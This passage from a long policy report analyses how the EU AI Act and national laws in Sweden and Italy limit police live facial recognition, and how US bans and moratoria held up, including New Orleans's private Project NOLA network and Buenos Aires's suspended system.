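- To locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years. This exception also covers convicted offenders who have yet to serve their sentences.

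Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, environmental crime, and organised or armed robbery. It does not include theft, burglary or sexual harassment. If the Act applied to British Transport Police, they could therefore not use LFR to look for people suspected only of harassing passengers.

Police must also be looking for a "specifically targeted individual". In one of the guidelines' examples, police put cameras at the entrances to a city festival and compare everyone's face with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. The Commission says this is unlawful. Drug trafficking is on the list of offences, but police may not scan a crowd just in the hope that a wanted person will turn up. They could search for one trafficker if they had his photograph and reason to believe he would be at the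 festival.

Most LFR in London would fail this test, because the Met takes a list of roughly 15,000 people to a crime hotspot without a particular reason to expect any one of them to be there. Its Use Case C, for searches based on specific intelligence, comes closer to the EU rule.

The exception for threats is more flexible. If police learn that a terrorist group plans to attack a specific place at a specific time, they can search for its known members without knowing which of them will carry out the attack. A threat to a power station or hospital can also qualify if disrupting it would endanger lives. General worries about crime or overcrowding do not justify a search, because searches on those grounds would lead to constant surveillance of everyone in the street.

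### Approval, emergencies and paperwork

Before its first live search, a police force has to assess how the system would affect people's rights, including those of passers-by, and whether something less intrusive would work. It also has to register the system in a non-public section of an EU database.

Each search then needs approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police have to present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit the search to the time, area and people strictly necessary, and the area should not normally be a whole city.

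In an emergency, police can start using live facial recognition without approval if getting it first would be effectively impossible. They must request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Police can also delay registration, but they still need a rights assessment before they start, which a force that has planned ahead will already have.

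Under the Act, an alert alone can't justify an arrest or any other decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. The British Transport Police's policy has the same rule for arrests.

It is less clear who is independent enough to approve a search. In *HK v Prokuratuur*, the EU's Court of Justice found that a public prosecutor who had been involved in an investigation was not neutral enough. The European Commission thinks similar reasoning may apply to LFR, which could be a problem for countries that let prosecutors approve searches.

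### An abducted child, a phone thief and two banned fans

Suppose a man abducts a child, and police have good reason to think he will take her through a city's main station. The first exception covers a search for her. If national law allows it, police can ask a judge to approve live facial recognition on the station's cameras for the next few hours. If the man's train leaves in ten minutes, they can start at once and ask for approval afterwards. They could probably search for him as well, because Annex II includes kidnapping.

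If a charity searched for the child without police instructions, the prohibition would not apply. The charity would still need a legal basis under data-protection law, which might be hard to find.

Under the guidelines, police may not use LFR to identify a shoplifter, and the same reasoning applies to someone who steals a phone on a shopping street. Theft is not in Annex II, so a national law can't allow a live search for the thief and a judge can't approve one. If the thief threatened the victim with a knife, the crime may be armed robbery, which is on the list. Police could also wait until the thief had left and search the recorded footage under the rules for retrospective searches.

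In the third case, a banned fan enters a stadium with a friend's ticket. If police use the stadium's ceiling cameras to look for him, all four parts of the prohibition apply. A stadium is publicly accessible even though fans need tickets, and keeping order at a match is law enforcement. Being banned does not fit any of the exceptions, so the search is unlawful. It could become lawful if police had concrete information that he planned to stab someone at the match. The case is harder if a court banned him as part of his sentence for grievous bodily injury. Police might argue that they were carrying out a criminal penalty for a listed offence, but they would still have to show that scanning the whole crowd was strictly necessary.

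In the fourth case, the club uses the same cameras to search for the same fan, but to enforce its own ban list. Article 5(1)(h) doesn't apply because the club isn't acting for the police. The club still has to comply with data-protection law. Under that law, the Danish regulator allowed Brøndby's system, while the French regulator warned Metz against a similar plan. If police asked the club to run the search and supervised it, the limits on police use would apply again.

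The difference between the two football cases is hard to justify to a supporter, since the software scans her face either way. The distinction makes more sense if the main danger is the state's power to arrest people. But a club that finds someone on its own initiative can still call the police, and the guidelines' test of detailed instruction and supervision allows a lot of informal cooperation.

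### How the EU arrived at this rule

In January 2020 a leaked draft of a Commission policy paper raised the idea of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years while regulators studied the risks. The published version omitted the ban.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have prohibited some live biometric identification by police, along with certain kinds of manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring (*Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). It already contained exceptions, including one for suspects in 32 categories of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

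In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a much broader ban. They wanted to prohibit automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces in any context, whether by face, walk or voice. The ban would also have applied to shops and stadiums, so the two banned fans would have been treated alike.

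In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position calling for a total ban on live identification in public spaces. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that several member states wanted more freedom for their police. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to keep the prohibition as the general rule, with exceptions. The final exception for suspects was narrower than the one the Commission originally proposed, with 16 categories of offence and a four-year threshold.

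### Sweden's permits for one person at a time

Sweden's parliament has passed a law that stays close to the Act. *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to the police and the security service.

In Sweden, each permit must identify the person police are looking for, the purpose, the area and a period of no more than one month. Police would need about 15,000 permits for a watchlist as long as that of London's Metropolitan Police. They may look for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is a victim of crime, which rules out a hiker lost in bad weather. The EU's AI Act does not impose this condition.

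A court approves searches in criminal investigations, on a prosecutor's application, but a prosecutor can approve searches to prevent crime or to find convicted offenders. This arrangement may satisfy *HK v Prokuratuur*, since a prosecutor has less of a stake in a search when there is no investigation to lead. Approval by a prosecutor is still a weaker check than approval by a court, and whether it complies with the ruling may depend on how closely the prosecutor works with the police who want the search.

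The court procedure also has a weakness. It takes place in writing, and the law excludes the public representatives who speak for privacy interests in some other Swedish surveillance cases, so no one argues for the passers-by. Someone whom police identify in an investigation generally has a right to be told, though police can delay this to protect their work. The thousands of other people whose faces the cameras scanned have no such right.

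### Italy's decree

Italy's government approved a decree on 4 August 2026 that would allow live searches to prevent specific threats and to find missing people or victims of certain crimes. Police would have to build a separate database for each purpose, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*.

| | Sweden | Italy, for preventive searches and missing people |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A court for investigations, a prosecutor for prevention and for finding convicted offenders | A public prosecutor |
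| Longest permit | One month | 15 days, with a possible extension of 15 |
| Missing people | Only if police suspect a crime against them | Included |
| Status | In force since 1 July 2026 | Approved in August 2026, but still unpublished in early September |

Accounts differ on who would approve searches in Italy. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, reports that both a prosecutor and a judge would check them, while Il Sole 24 Ore mentions only a prosecutor for preventive searches. Both could be right, because a hearing paper published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of Italy's parliament, describes a separate procedure for live searches in criminal proceedings. If a prosecutor alone approves preventive searches, Italy faces the same question about independence as Sweden.

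The decree's rule on deletion also has a gap. If a search lacks approval, police must delete the data unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis", which the decree doesn't clearly define. Italy's data-protection authority had asked the government to define the exception in law, and warned that a vague one would substantially weaken people's protection. The exception also seems hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires police to delete everything if they start in an emergency and then fail to get approval.

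The most controversial part of the decree concerns retrospective searches. According to Magenta, the July draft would have let police collect biometric data from everyone passing through places such as squares and stadiums and store it for seven days. If a crime took place, they could then compare the data with a suspect's. The government argued that collecting the data and recognising someone were separate stages. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the plan went against the spirit of EU law.

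The Italian government may be right that this is not real-time identification, and so falls outside Article 5(1)(h), if the comparison happens only after people have left. Police would still hold data on everyone for a week. The Met deletes such data almost immediately, so on this point the Italian draft was more intrusive than the British practice that EU law would prohibit.

At Rome's Olimpico stadium, for example, software could compare a suspect's face with those of all the spectators, according to IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet. In March 2025 the interior minister told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. A little over two months later the data-protection authority challenged its use and the ministry suspended it. The new decree could give the system the legal basis it lacked.

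In March, during a dispute over Italy's separate moratorium, the digital-rights group Hermes Center (2026) pointed out that until this year the country's police could use facial recognition only to search recorded video. On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that live use had begun. If the decree had still not taken effect by then, police would have needed another national law to use LFR lawfully.

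### Other member states

Sweden is one of a growing number of European states that allow police to use LFR, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. German states write most police law, and Hesse's law allows the judge-approved searches around Frankfurt's main station. The purposes police give for those searches largely match the Act's first two exceptions.

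A 2023 French law let police use software to detect suspicious events in crowds around the Paris Olympics, but it excluded facial recognition. It therefore can't serve as the national law that the AI Act requires before police can use live facial recognition.

Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy. According to the Act's preamble, Denmark is not bound by Article 5(1)(h), and Ireland is not bound in some areas of police cooperation. Denmark's parliament could therefore give its police wider powers than Sweden's parliament can, though Danish police would still have to respect human-rights and data-protection law.

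The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the digital omnibus package. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*. The prohibition on live police use is not one of those duties and apparently is unchanged. The delay matters more for retrospective police searches and for private systems such as a club's ceiling cameras, because the Act mostly regulates both as high-risk. Police must still do a rights assessment before using LFR, because Article 5 itself requires one.

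### A ban with exceptions or a permission with conditions

A Commission spokesperson called the rule "a clear prohibition" in July 2026, when journalists asked about Italy's plans. Patrick Breyer, a German MEP when the Act passed, said it "effectively allows" police to introduce error-prone facial surveillance in public, according to The National Pulse, a right-wing American website.

The Commission's description is more accurate for the kind of LFR that British police use most. No member state bound by the rule can let its police scan the crowd on a busy street for anyone on a long watchlist. The Act itself also gives police no power to scan people. They need a national law for that, and might well have needed one without the Act.

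Breyer's description better fits searches for people suspected of serious crimes. A government can get this power by passing an ordinary law, and the Act provides a list of purposes it can copy. Sweden's law follows that list closely. If the EU had started from Parliament's total ban, some governments might have hesitated to propose LFR, and the ban would have prevented them from doing so.

The EU approach should produce far fewer false alerts than the British one. If the rate is proportional to the length of the watchlist, the National Physical Laboratory's figure for Corsight's software implies about one false alert per 100 million passers-by when the watchlist contains a single photograph. But police would have to scan many more people for each person they find. Swedish police searching at a station used by 100,000 people a day could scan all of them and find nobody.

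The amount of scanning will therefore depend on how often police use the exceptions. Twelve one-month permits for twelve different suspects could keep LFR running at the same station all year. A strict judge would ask for evidence that each suspect was likely to pass through and would probably refuse most requests, but a less careful one might approve them all. Commuters would then face almost permanent LFR, even though the law prohibits it in principle.

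The Act requires police to notify national regulators of each use and the Commission to publish combined figures every year. Those figures would be more useful if they included how many hours the cameras ran and how many faces they scanned, as well as the number of permits.

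## Whether bans and limits have held

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen others followed within three years. Almost all of these bans are still law, but police in some cities have got around them by asking outsiders to run searches. The first large live facial recognition network in the United States developed in New Orleans, where local rules didn't allow police to use one.

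### San Francisco, Boston and Portland

*The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) lists 15 American cities and one county that have banned or suspended police use of the technology since 2019. The list includes San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, but omits Boston, whose council unanimously passed a ban in June 2020.

| | San Francisco, 2019 | Boston, 2020 | Portland, Oregon, 2020 |
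|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All 53 city departments | City departments and officials | City departments, and businesses in places open to the public |
| Main exceptions | Areas of the airport and port under federal control | Evidence that the city did not ask for, and unlocking devices | Unlocking devices, and use that other laws require |
| Enforcement | Residents can seek a court order after giving the city notice | Residents can seek a court order | People can sue a business for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater |
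| Known breaches by police | At least five requests to outside agencies | None widely reported | None widely reported |

San Francisco's supervisors soon had to amend their ban because it had accidentally outlawed the city's own iPhones. In March 2024 voters also loosened the wider surveillance ordinance, letting police use some new technologies for a year before submitting a policy on them. Portland's council passed a general resolution on surveillance in 2023. Tracol says all the bans on his list were still in force in 2025, though the one in Springfield, Massachusetts, was a moratorium due to end that year. Boston's ban also appears to be in force.

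Officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, covertly asked police in neighbouring towns to run facial recognition searches, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). San Francisco's police admitted to at least five requests to outside agencies. None produced a match, and the city imposed no penalty. Austin officers got results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times.

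These were retrospective searches, and a handful of requests over several years is few for a large city. The true number could be higher, since an officer can send a photograph to a friend in another force without leaving a record in his own. The lack of reported breaches in Boston and Portland may mean that police there obeyed the rules, or just that nobody has looked as closely. Tracol suggests assessing how well the bans have worked, which implies that nobody has done so systematically.

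No city with a ban seems to have set up its own live facial recognition (LFR) cameras, but hardly any city without a ban has either, so this is only limited evidence that bans work. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried LFR in a busy nightlife district in 2001 and gave up after it failed to identify anyone on their list. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never turned it on because they expected public opposition, according to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). Public opposition may have done as much as the bans to keep American police from using LFR.

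### How New Orleans banned the technology and then let it back in

New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In November 2020 a local news site, The Lens, reported that the police had access to it through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. The police superintendent said he hadn't known about this.

A month later the city council voted 6–1 to ban it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. City officials could not use the software or information derived from it, except evidence from a search that took place without the city's request or knowledge. This was stricter than Boston's rule, which forbids only requests for searches.

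Councillor Jason Williams drafted the ban with a campaign group called Eye on Surveillance. Their first version would also have required council approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The council removed those requirements before the vote, so it had a strict ban but no routine way to check whether police were obeying it.

The ban lasted about 19 months. Police Magazine (2022) reported that the council voted 4–2 in July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, to let police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil-liberties group, said both the police and the councillors behind the change had admitted there was no evidence that it would reduce violence.

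The Lens reported that an earlier draft would have let police use the software to investigate any crime, as long as the city didn't own it. The final, narrower rules required officers to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police had to report their searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public.

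### The private network that sent alerts to police

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, runs Project NOLA, a non-profit with access to about 5,000 cameras on bars, homes, churches and other private buildings. In early 2023 Lagarde used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras that could recognise a face from about 700 feet away, and roughly 200 of the network's cameras now have this ability. When one of them matched a passer-by with someone on his watchlist, an app sent the person's name and location to police officers' phones.

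In one case the Post traced, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde searched old footage for the man's clothes, found a clearer view of his face and used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective compared that name with photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later a camera in the French Quarter detected him and alerted police, who arrested him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition.

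Project NOLA says its cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests. The Post found that at least four people arrested with the network's help faced only non-violent charges. Officers did not mention facial recognition in most of the arrest reports the newspaper examined in detail, and the department left all of these cases out of its mandatory reports to the council. The approved route through Baton Rouge had led to only one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow. That explains why officers preferred the app, but it also means the council's safeguards applied to a system police hardly used.

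Williams, who had become the city's chief prosecutor, defended the arrangement by comparing a tip from Lagarde to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. The comparison fits an unsolicited tip, but not the phone case, in which a detective supplied the pictures. A neighbour also can't recognise hundreds of wanted people. Stanley reports that the police had also let Project NOLA put cameras on city property.

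Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. But the hosts are mostly protecting their own premises, and passersby have no such control. The city's chief public defender also pointed out that a private group doesn't have to disclose information about its matches that a defendant might need in court.

Project NOLA's watchlists had about 250 people on them in December 2025, and its cameras produced hundreds of alerts on busy days, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some people on the lists may have walked past many cameras in a day, or many of the alerts may have been wrong. Project NOLA doesn't seem to have published an error rate.

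Some of those people were wanted by police, and Lagarde had chosen others himself because he thought they were involved in serious crime. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who obtained thousands of pages of police records, told Stanley that staff had also added associates of suspected gang members after finding them on social media. No public body had to approve this function creep in the watchlist.

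### What New Orleans did after the disclosure

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Lagarde on 8 April 2025 to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure they were legal. The Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February and published its investigation in May.

Councillors Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas then proposed to legalise live use. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that their ordinance would have allowed it in cases involving missing people and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Police could have worked with Project NOLA or built their own system, which Kirkpatrick preferred. The ordinance would have barred any use for immigration enforcement.

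Keeping that last promise might have required officers to break state law. A Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2025 makes it a crime for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration authorities. Councillor JP Morrell planned to vote against the ordinance for this reason. Thomas withdrew it in August, and his mayoral campaign said it needed further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

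The 2022 rules therefore stayed in force, but live facial recognition continued. Lagarde told Axios that he still sent matches to state police and federal agencies. He told NPR that he also sent New Orleans police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted someone officers were looking for. In December 2025, Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that officers could watch the cameras remotely again, though without automatic face alerts.

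Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that officers were still asking Lagarde to find suspects from photographs in November 2025, seven months after the pause. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints because it decided that these requests did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley thinks the practice probably continued into 2026, but the records stop in November.

An undated draft policy from the New Orleans Police Department, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let officers use facial recognition to locate people with outstanding arrest warrants, among others. Officers would have to log every request, including those to "any outside entity", so if the department adopted the policy, they could hardly claim that a request to Lagarde didn't count. But a policy can't override the council's ordinance, and the police don't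 seem to have adopted the draft.

The council voted in August 2026 to require quarterly reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). It doesn't seem to have voted on facial recognition since Thomas withdrew the ordinance. Because the council hasn't acted, the police have not been able to build their own live system, and a heavily contested surveillance network remains in private hands.

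### Moratoria that lapsed and moratoria that lasted

Several legislatures have tried a pause, with very different results.

| Place | What it paused | How it could end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 | Facial recognition on police body cameras | Automatically, after three years | Expired on 1 January 2023 |
| Vermont, 2020 | Police use | Only if legislators approved use | Still in force in 2025, with an exception for child sexual exploitation |
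| Virginia, 2021 | Use by local and campus police | Only if legislators approved use | Legislators approved use a year later, but not live tracking |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Use by businesses, residents and most city agencies | Automatically, unless the council extended it | Expired at the end of 2022 |
| Italy, 2021 | Facial recognition cameras in public places, with exceptions for law enforcement | On a set date, or earlier if a new law passed | Extended once, to the end of 2025 |

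Baltimore's moratorium barred businesses from using facial recognition for 16 months. Violators could face a fine or up to a year in jail. Police could still use the technology because Maryland, rather than the city, controlled the police department. When the moratorium expired, businesses could use it again without a council vote.

California's moratorium ended in a similar way, lapsing because a bill to make it permanent failed in the state senate in 2022.

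Vermont and Virginia started with nearly the same rule, which barred police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorized it. Vermont has since added one narrow exception, which lets police investigating the sexual exploitation of children search lawfully seized devices and other electronic media for a particular person's image. The exception does not allow live facial recognition on streets.

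Virginia's legislators undid most of the state's original moratorium by giving police much broader permission to use facial recognition from July 2022. Officers can search for someone without a warrant if they reasonably suspect that the person committed a crime. Misusing the system is a criminal offence. The legislators had to vote openly for the change, and they kept a ban on tracking people live in public.

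Tracol says American cities and states reconsidered their restrictions only because violent crime rose and people argued that facial recognition would help solve it. That fits New Orleans in 2022. If he is right, political support for these limits depends heavily on the crime rate, and a pause is most likely to end when people are frightened, whatever the evidence on accuracy or bias.

Italy's moratorium on facial recognition covered public bodies and private companies, but it let courts and prosecutors use the technology, and police too if the data-protection authority approved. The authority enforced the moratorium in 2022 by opening an inquiry into the southern city of Lecce, which planned to install facial recognition cameras, and reminding other councils that they couldn't use the technology yet. Parliament extended the moratorium in 2023 because it still hadn't passed a law specific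 to the technology. By October 2026 police had reportedly begun using live facial recognition.

Italy's moratorium held back town councils for several years, while the national government prepared wider powers for the police. Some people had wanted the pause so that Italy could settle on strong safeguards, but the decree that followed in 2026 still had gaps.

### Congress and the states

Members of the US Congress first proposed a federal moratorium in 2020 and reintroduced it in 2021 and March 2023. The bill would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress specifically authorised it, and withheld some police funding from states and cities that didn't adopt similar limits. It has never passed, and Tracol thinks the facial recognition bills in Congress have no chance because the two parties won't work together on them.

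Federal funding now gives some cities a reason to relax their limits. The Trump administration's $300 million Model Cities programme pays for high-tech policing in places that cooperate with mass deportation and its other priorities, according to *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026). New Orleans needed the money but announced on 31 August 2026 that it would not apply. Its mayor, Helena Moreno, had argued for the city's facial recognition ban as a councillor in 2020.

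The Department of Homeland Security has also drawn up plans to give local police facial recognition technology, according to *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, 2026). Local rules that cover only purchases would not apply to a free federal tool. The bans in San Francisco and Boston cover use as well as purchase, so officers there would still break local law by using it. However, those cities can't stop federal agents from using the same tool on their streets.

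States have done more than Congress. As of May 2025, Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia barred their police from using live facial recognition to identify or track people, as did at least 19 cities in nine other states, according to a trade group the Post cites. Maryland's law took effect in October 2024, so Baltimore's police now face a limit on live use that the city's moratorium did not impose on them.

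New Jersey is moving more slowly. A bill there would require the attorney general to study which facial recognition tools police can use and how accurate they are, then recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). The bill would not restrict live use in the meantime.

### Nine million requests in Buenos Aires

Limits can also fail where the law permits the technology. Buenos Aires began using LFR in April 2019 to find fugitives on a national list of around 40,000 people. In 2020 the city's legislature wrote the system into law, restricted it to people wanted by the courts and required outside oversight.

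The list itself caused serious mistakes. In 2019 police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because someone had entered his identity number on the list instead of that of a wanted man with the same name. The software had recognised him correctly, so more accurate facial recognition would not have prevented his detention.

A digital-rights group sued the city. The judge asked the national identity registry, which supplied the photographs, how often the city had requested people's biometric data. The registry's records showed more than nine million requests, too many to be explained by a search for 40,000 fugitives. Some were for data on politicians, journalists and human-rights campaigners. The city said it had made many of the requests for other purposes, and a request for someone's data doesn't prove that the cameras were looking for that person.

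The judge suspended the system in April 2022. That September another judge ruled that the city had operated it unconstitutionally, partly because the required oversight was not working. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2023 and said the city would need functioning oversight and a check for discriminatory effects before restarting the system.

The courts enforced the limit, but only after three years. By then the system had been off since early 2020 because of the pandemic, so the suspension only prevented a restart. The 2022 ruling was of little practical benefit to anyone whose data the city had wrongly requested in 2019.

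### France's temporary Olympic law

France's Olympic law excluded facial recognition but allowed the use of software to detect events such as abandoned bags, fires and dangerous crowding. Parliament called this an experiment and set it to end on 31 March 2025.

A committee that evaluated the trial found that the software was fairly good at some tasks, such as spotting people entering a forbidden area, but struggled with others, such as detecting abandoned objects. The government still wanted to continue, but its first attempt failed in April 2025, when France's Constitutional Council struck out an extension that legislators had added to a transport security law. Parliament has since found another way to extend the scheme, which Privacy International cites as a case of exceptional surveillance becoming entrenched.

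The expiry date had some effect, because the government had to ask for more time and its first attempt failed. Parliament then granted the extension without waiting for convincing results. The extended measure still seems to exclude facial recognition, so France is a clear example of a measure lasting longer than planned, but not of the Olympic cameras gaining the power to identify people.

French police broke the rules on facial recognition elsewhere. While investigating riots in Fosses, north of Paris, in 2023, gendarmes uploaded photographs of two suspects to software from the Israeli company BriefCam. The software identified both men in the footage, but investigators later found that neither had taken part in the damage. Tracol reports that the gendarmes had not asked a judge or prosecutor for approval and had left the search out of the case file.

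The French data-protection authority found no live use, but in late 2024 it ordered the interior ministry to remove the facial recognition function or disable it by default. BriefCam's software also has many functions that don't involve faces, such as searching video for a particular vehicle. If police buy it for those functions, a setting may be all that separates lawful from unlawful use.

### Why some limits last longer than others

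The weakest limits cover the police but not people who might search for them. New Orleans's 2022 rules detailed how officers should request a search from the state, but the police treated a request to Lagarde as outside those rules. A ban that also covers "information obtained from" facial recognition is harder to avoid, but San Francisco's ban had that wording and its officers still sent photographs to other agencies.

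Unsolicited tips are a harder problem. Boston's officers can use a match they didn't ask for. This exception seems reasonable if another force happens to identify a murderer, but it would also allow a private network to watch for everyone the police wanted, as long as nobody in the police asked it to. The test in New Orleans's original ban would have closed much of this gap, because the police plainly knew about Project NOLA. Portland restricts the scanning itself, so a bar that scanned its customers for a network like Lagarde's would probably break the city's ban on business use, though a camera on a private house might not.

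Portland, Oregon, is also unusual in letting people claim money without proving much of a loss. At $1,000 a day, a shop that scanned customers for a year could owe one of them $365,000, if a court counted every day. Portland, Maine, where voters strengthened a ban on city use in November 2020, offers at least $1,000 per violation to people the police scan unlawfully. In New Orleans, by contrast, Wollenweber complained to the department about its own officers, and it cleared them.

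A right to sue is of little use to people who don't know they were scanned. The man arrested for snatching a phone could not have learned from the police report that a live alert had led officers to him. If legislators want people to enforce a ban by suing, they also need to require police to disclose the use of facial recognition to defendants, and businesses to disclose it to customers.

Good records matter for the same reason. The best evidence in Buenos Aires came from the national registry, which had counted the city's requests on its own computers. The New Orleans council relied on the police's own reports, which left out every arrest involving Project NOLA. Police would find it much harder to leave searches on an official system out of an automatic log held by an outside body. The log would not record an officer texting a photograph to a friend, so an inspector would also need the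 power to examine phones and emails.

Records alone don't deter anyone, though. San Francisco's supervisors learned of the unlawful requests from the police and did nothing about them.

When a surveillance law expires, people can gain or lose protection, depending on whether the law permitted the surveillance or banned it. Baltimore's and California's bans ended because legislators failed to renew them, while France's permission for Olympic surveillance would have ended if Parliament had done nothing. Someone who distrusts the police has reason to prefer a ban with no end date, or a permission that ends unless legislators vote to renew it. That vote would be a better test of whether the surveillance should continue if legislators first had to see the number of scans, mistakes and arrests, and if police had to switch the cameras off until the vote took place.
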